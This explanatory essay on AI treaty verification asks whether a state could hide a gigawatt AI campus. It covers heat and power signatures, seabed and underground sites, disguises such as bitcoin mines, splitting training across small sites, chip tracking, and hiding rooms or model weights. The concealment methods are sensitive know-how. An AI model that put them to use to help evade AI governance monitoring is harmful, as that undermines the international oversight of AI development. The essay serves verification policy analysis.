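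A gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. It needs either its own power plant or a substation with high-voltage lines. Pylons and the strip of cleared land beneath them are easy to see, but a state can bury the cable at extra cost.

National electricity statistics might not reveal a gigawatt campus in a large country. According to Epoch AI, 1 GW is about 3% of the electricity Britain generates but less than 0.1% of what China does. An unexplained gigawatt of demand would therefore be obvious in Britain's statistics but too small to distinguish from ordinary errors and fluctuations in China's. The engineers who run the local grid would notice it in either country.

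### Underground or underwater

A data center deep in a mine can't be photographed from above, but it produces as much heat as one on the surface. Cooling it with air would take about 70 intake shafts and 70 exhaust shafts, each ten meters wide. Cooling it with river water would take only two tunnels. The builders would also have to dispose of the excavated rock, though they could pass the work off as mining.

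Ground sensors might pick up vibrations from the machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since someone has to place them near the site. They add that damping the vibrations could defeat the sensors.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They assumed 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. Cooling was the easy part. The water above the pods warms by roughly

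temperature rise = power / (heat capacity × current speed × width × depth)

where the width is that of the group of pods and the depth is that of the layer in which the warm water mixes. With 200 MW, a width of 100 meters and a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters a second keeps the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. By the same formula, a gigawatt spread over five times the width would warm the water no more than that.

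Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometers. That plant releases the water at the surface from a single point, whereas data center pods on the seabed would spread their heat out at depth.

Construction is a much bigger obstacle to hiding a campus underwater. A gigawatt would take 500 pods of 2 MW each, and the largest module that Teague and colleagues found in operation, off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 MW and isn't completely submerged. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs, so monitors could watch them all.

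Repairs would make a gigawatt campus even harder to conceal. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a campus with 400,000 chips would have one about every eight minutes. Many of the fixes require a technician to clean or reconnect a cable by hand.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could more easily hide an AI site underground or in an ordinary industrial building. They compared sites of 150 to 200 MW, and a gigawatt site would be much harder to hide by either method. On physical grounds alone, the easiest gigawatt campus to hide would be underground, beside deep water, with a buried power cable, but thousands of builders would still have to keep it secret.

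### A private power plant

A campus that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in a power company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring, and note that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power could make it look normal.

But generating a gigawatt on site creates more to hide. Gas turbines that turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity would release another 1.5 GW as heat, so the site would give off 2.5 GW of heat altogether. It would need about 83 turbines of the average size that xAI used in Memphis, along with a pipeline to feed them. Running turbines would also show up in thermal images.

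Scher and Thiergart mention that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or, in some cases, the low hundreds. Reactors need no pipeline and produce no exhaust, but a gigawatt campus would need ten of them at 100 MW each, and a reactor typically gives off about twice as much waste heat as it produces electricity.

### Disguises and military zones

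A state could build the campus in the open and pass it off as another kind of plant that draws a lot of power around the clock, such as an aluminum smelter, paper mill or chemical plant. But these plants take in raw materials and ship out products, and an analyst who saw neither happening would wonder what the site was for.

A bitcoin mine is a better disguise for an AI campus because it also houses many computers that give off heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The largest draw up to 500 MW, so a gigawatt mine would be twice their size and would attract attention for that reason alone.

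The simplest way to disguise an AI campus is to present it as an ordinary data center, which conceals its purpose but not the building. An ordinary data center would also have cooling towers, generators and a substation, so the owner doesn't have to explain them. The story is also plausible because most data centers mainly run things other than AI.

Building the campus in a military zone would keep out reporters and inspectors, and the state could close the airspace to drones and planes, but satellites could still pass overhead without permission. A new gigawatt substation on a military base would also attract more interest from foreign intelligence services than one in a business park. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because no government wants foreign inspectors there.

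### A hundred small sites

To avoid detection, a state could divide a one-gigawatt campus's chips among 100 sites of 10 MW, each with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. None of these sites would need a pipeline or thousands of builders. Scher and Thiergart worry about even smaller sites. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips, which draws about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes.

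The divided campus could still run a finished model, because each site can use its own copy and the copies don't need to communicate. Training one large model across the sites is harder, because the chips have to keep combining their results.

In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to bring the copies back into line. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up 2 bytes. A full update is then 16 trillion bits. If the sites exchange one every 10 seconds, each needs a connection of 1.6 trillion bits a second. If they exchange one only every 500 steps, the average falls to 3.2 billion bits a second, which a commercial fiber line can carry. (The size and timings are invented for illustration.)

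Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers, using its own very fast network. Public estimates are that the largest early version was trained on 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips. Training across large sites therefore works, but methods that need much less communication had been shown to work mostly in small academic experiments when Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024. They expected larger runs to become practical, and suggested that a state could easily afford to pay 30% more to train across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. They assumed the 30% figure, and their example was a tenth the size of a gigawatt campus.

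AI companies have had little reason to test splitting a training run across a hundred small sites. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that single data centers were growing fast enough to handle the largest training runs for another two years. It thought centralized training would probably remain the norm, partly because connections between sites add points of failure.

Dividing the campus also gives searchers more chances. If each of 100 sites independently has a 1% chance of discovery in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. Searchers would find only one site on average, so the state would keep 99% of its computing capacity. But if it had signed a treaty, a single discovery would show that it was cheating. Training across the sites would also send steady traffic over outside lines, where an intelligence service might detect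 it, while in a single campus that traffic stays indoors.

### How small a site can searchers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers can find most AI sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller sites are harder to find because their cooling equipment is less distinctive and there are many more buildings to check. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

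The 10 MW figure is based only on Joshua Clymer's small test, so searchers may be able to find smaller sites. Active concealment raises the minimum size they can find by an unknown amount. Koopmanschap and Barten say that such concealment is under-investigated and that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible.

A gigawatt campus is 100 times larger than the 10 MW threshold and about 10 times larger than the biggest hidden site discussed. Chip ownership data also gives a rough upper limit on hidden computing capacity, which doesn't depend on anyone seeing the building. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, with no company identified, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

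Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A gigawatt campus would need about that many if each were as fast as an H100. To fill a secret campus, a state would therefore have to collect nearly all the untraced chips in the world or hide chips whose owner is known. Hiding chips with a known owner is more plausible, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The number of untraced chips will also rise if chip production grows faster than investigators can trace them.

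### Horinger, a test in a less open country

Most of the sites that outsiders have studied closely are in the United States, where they can check pictures against permits. China publishes less. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure one of the country's largest AI data centers, which Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia.

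The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so Epoch AI concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, it found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of computers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the buildings through a series of images. Colored smears from spinning fans suggested that the first building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August. One image also seemed to show water vapor above the towers. Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings use 170 MW for computing, and that the fourth will bring the total to 216 MW in December. The 216 MW estimate is below the 286 MW of capacity because local reports say about 76% of racks are in use.

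Epoch AI is much less certain about the chips, because it had to infer their types from Huawei's sales. It estimates the computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The Horinger campus was never secret. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and a local government announced in September 2026 that the fourth building had passed a completion step. Horinger shows that outsiders can measure a known Chinese site fairly well without American-style permits, but it is weak evidence of whether they could find a hidden one.

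Chinese authorities often advertise such projects. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) promotes another computing hub in the region, Ulanqab, and includes a drone photograph of a data center there. Plans also leak. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), people familiar with the AI company's plans said it is building a data center there for at least 160,000 Huawei chips. If those chips use as much power as Epoch AI expects similar ones at Horinger to use, the site would draw about 280 MW for computing.

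Cottier and Bye report that Epoch AI searched China's major hubs and found only two other AI data centers likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and none close to a gigawatt. That search would have missed a hidden campus, but a gigawatt campus would need several times as many advanced chips as Horinger, which already had an estimated 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold.

Less efficient chips also make hiding harder. By Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power as Abilene for the same computing capacity. A Chinese copy of Abilene using Huawei's current chips would therefore need to get rid of around 2 GW of heat from its computers alone.

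### The comparison with uranium enrichment

States have hidden large industrial projects before. The Manhattan Project built a uranium enrichment plant about half a mile long at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, so that the uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Like other early enrichment plants, this one used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors pump uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The compressors use enormous amounts of electricity and produce a lot of heat. The United States could keep the plant's purpose secret partly because nobody had satellites.

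Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, need about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs for the same amount of enrichment. Iran was able to build a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies still found it, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it in 2009, before it started enriching uranium.

A gigawatt campus is similar in size and heat to a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium. AI may be moving toward something more like centrifuges, because training a model of a given ability takes less power each year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates from about 2024 that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 a year and that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1 GW now would need about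 20 MW in two and a half years, the same 50-fold reduction as in switching from diffusion to centrifuges.

The best models may still need gigawatt campuses, because AI companies use efficiency gains to make their models more capable. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. A state trying to match the leaders would need a large, conspicuous site, while a state content to be a few years behind could use a site that is much easier to hide.

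Enrichment can also leave traces of uranium that inspectors can collect with a cloth and test, but a trained model is a computer file and leaves no such residue.

### Looking for hidden sites under a treaty

Whether a gigawatt campus can be concealed would matter most if governments agreed to limit AI development and suspected one another of cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that they could verify many such agreements without speculative new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions.

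Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitoring of AI chips into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centers, making sure that new chips go only to declared data centers, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. As sites get smaller, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other two tasks do.

How small a site matters depends on the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The strictest limit is 10<sup>24</sup> and the loosest is 10<sup>27</sup>. The time a hidden site would need to reach a limit is

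time = limit / (number of H100-equivalents × operations per second)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 8-bit precision. The table assumes that it averages a third of that.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 6 months | 480 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 hours | 5 years |
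| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 hours | 6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | 25 minutes | 18 days |

Under the loosest limit, a violator would want at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be difficult to hide. Under the strictest limit, someone could break the rules in six months with a single container of chips that no satellite would find. A treaty that depended on finding every hidden building could therefore work only with a fairly loose limit.

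Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. If that worked, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, to find chips that already existed when the treaty took effect. They would also avoid inspecting the many data centers that have no AI chips. But a state may already have a stockpile of chips before tracking starts.

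Monitors would still look for buildings as a second check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections with satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data center equipment. It says monitors using these methods would struggle to find sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden by people who keep secrets carefully. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check that states are obeying limits on research, including a group that deals with covert projects.

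Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly check the declared sites. To find undeclared sites, inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have their own spies and satellites. The Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation.

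People may be the best source of information about a secret gigawatt campus. Thousands of them would have helped build it, and any one could tell an inspector where to look. Most of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protections for whistleblowers.

### Hiding the purpose, the user or the output

A state or company that can't hide a campus can still keep its work there secret. Cooling towers can suggest that a building holds AI chips, as at Horinger, but they don't show what the chips are doing.

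The user is easier to hide. A government agency could quietly rent part of a well-known campus, and nothing on the outside would change.

A gigawatt AI campus may be the size of a small town and visible from space, but the model it trains is the easiest part to conceal. A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive small enough to carry in a coat pocket.

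A large campus can conceal a smaller data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that declared data centers might contain hidden rooms, and proposes checks to rule them out. An extra 10 MW of chips would add only 1% to the power use of a gigawatt campus, while power estimates from satellite images can easily be off by 40%. In a separate building, the same chips would need their own cooling and power supply, and the operator would have to explain what the building was for.
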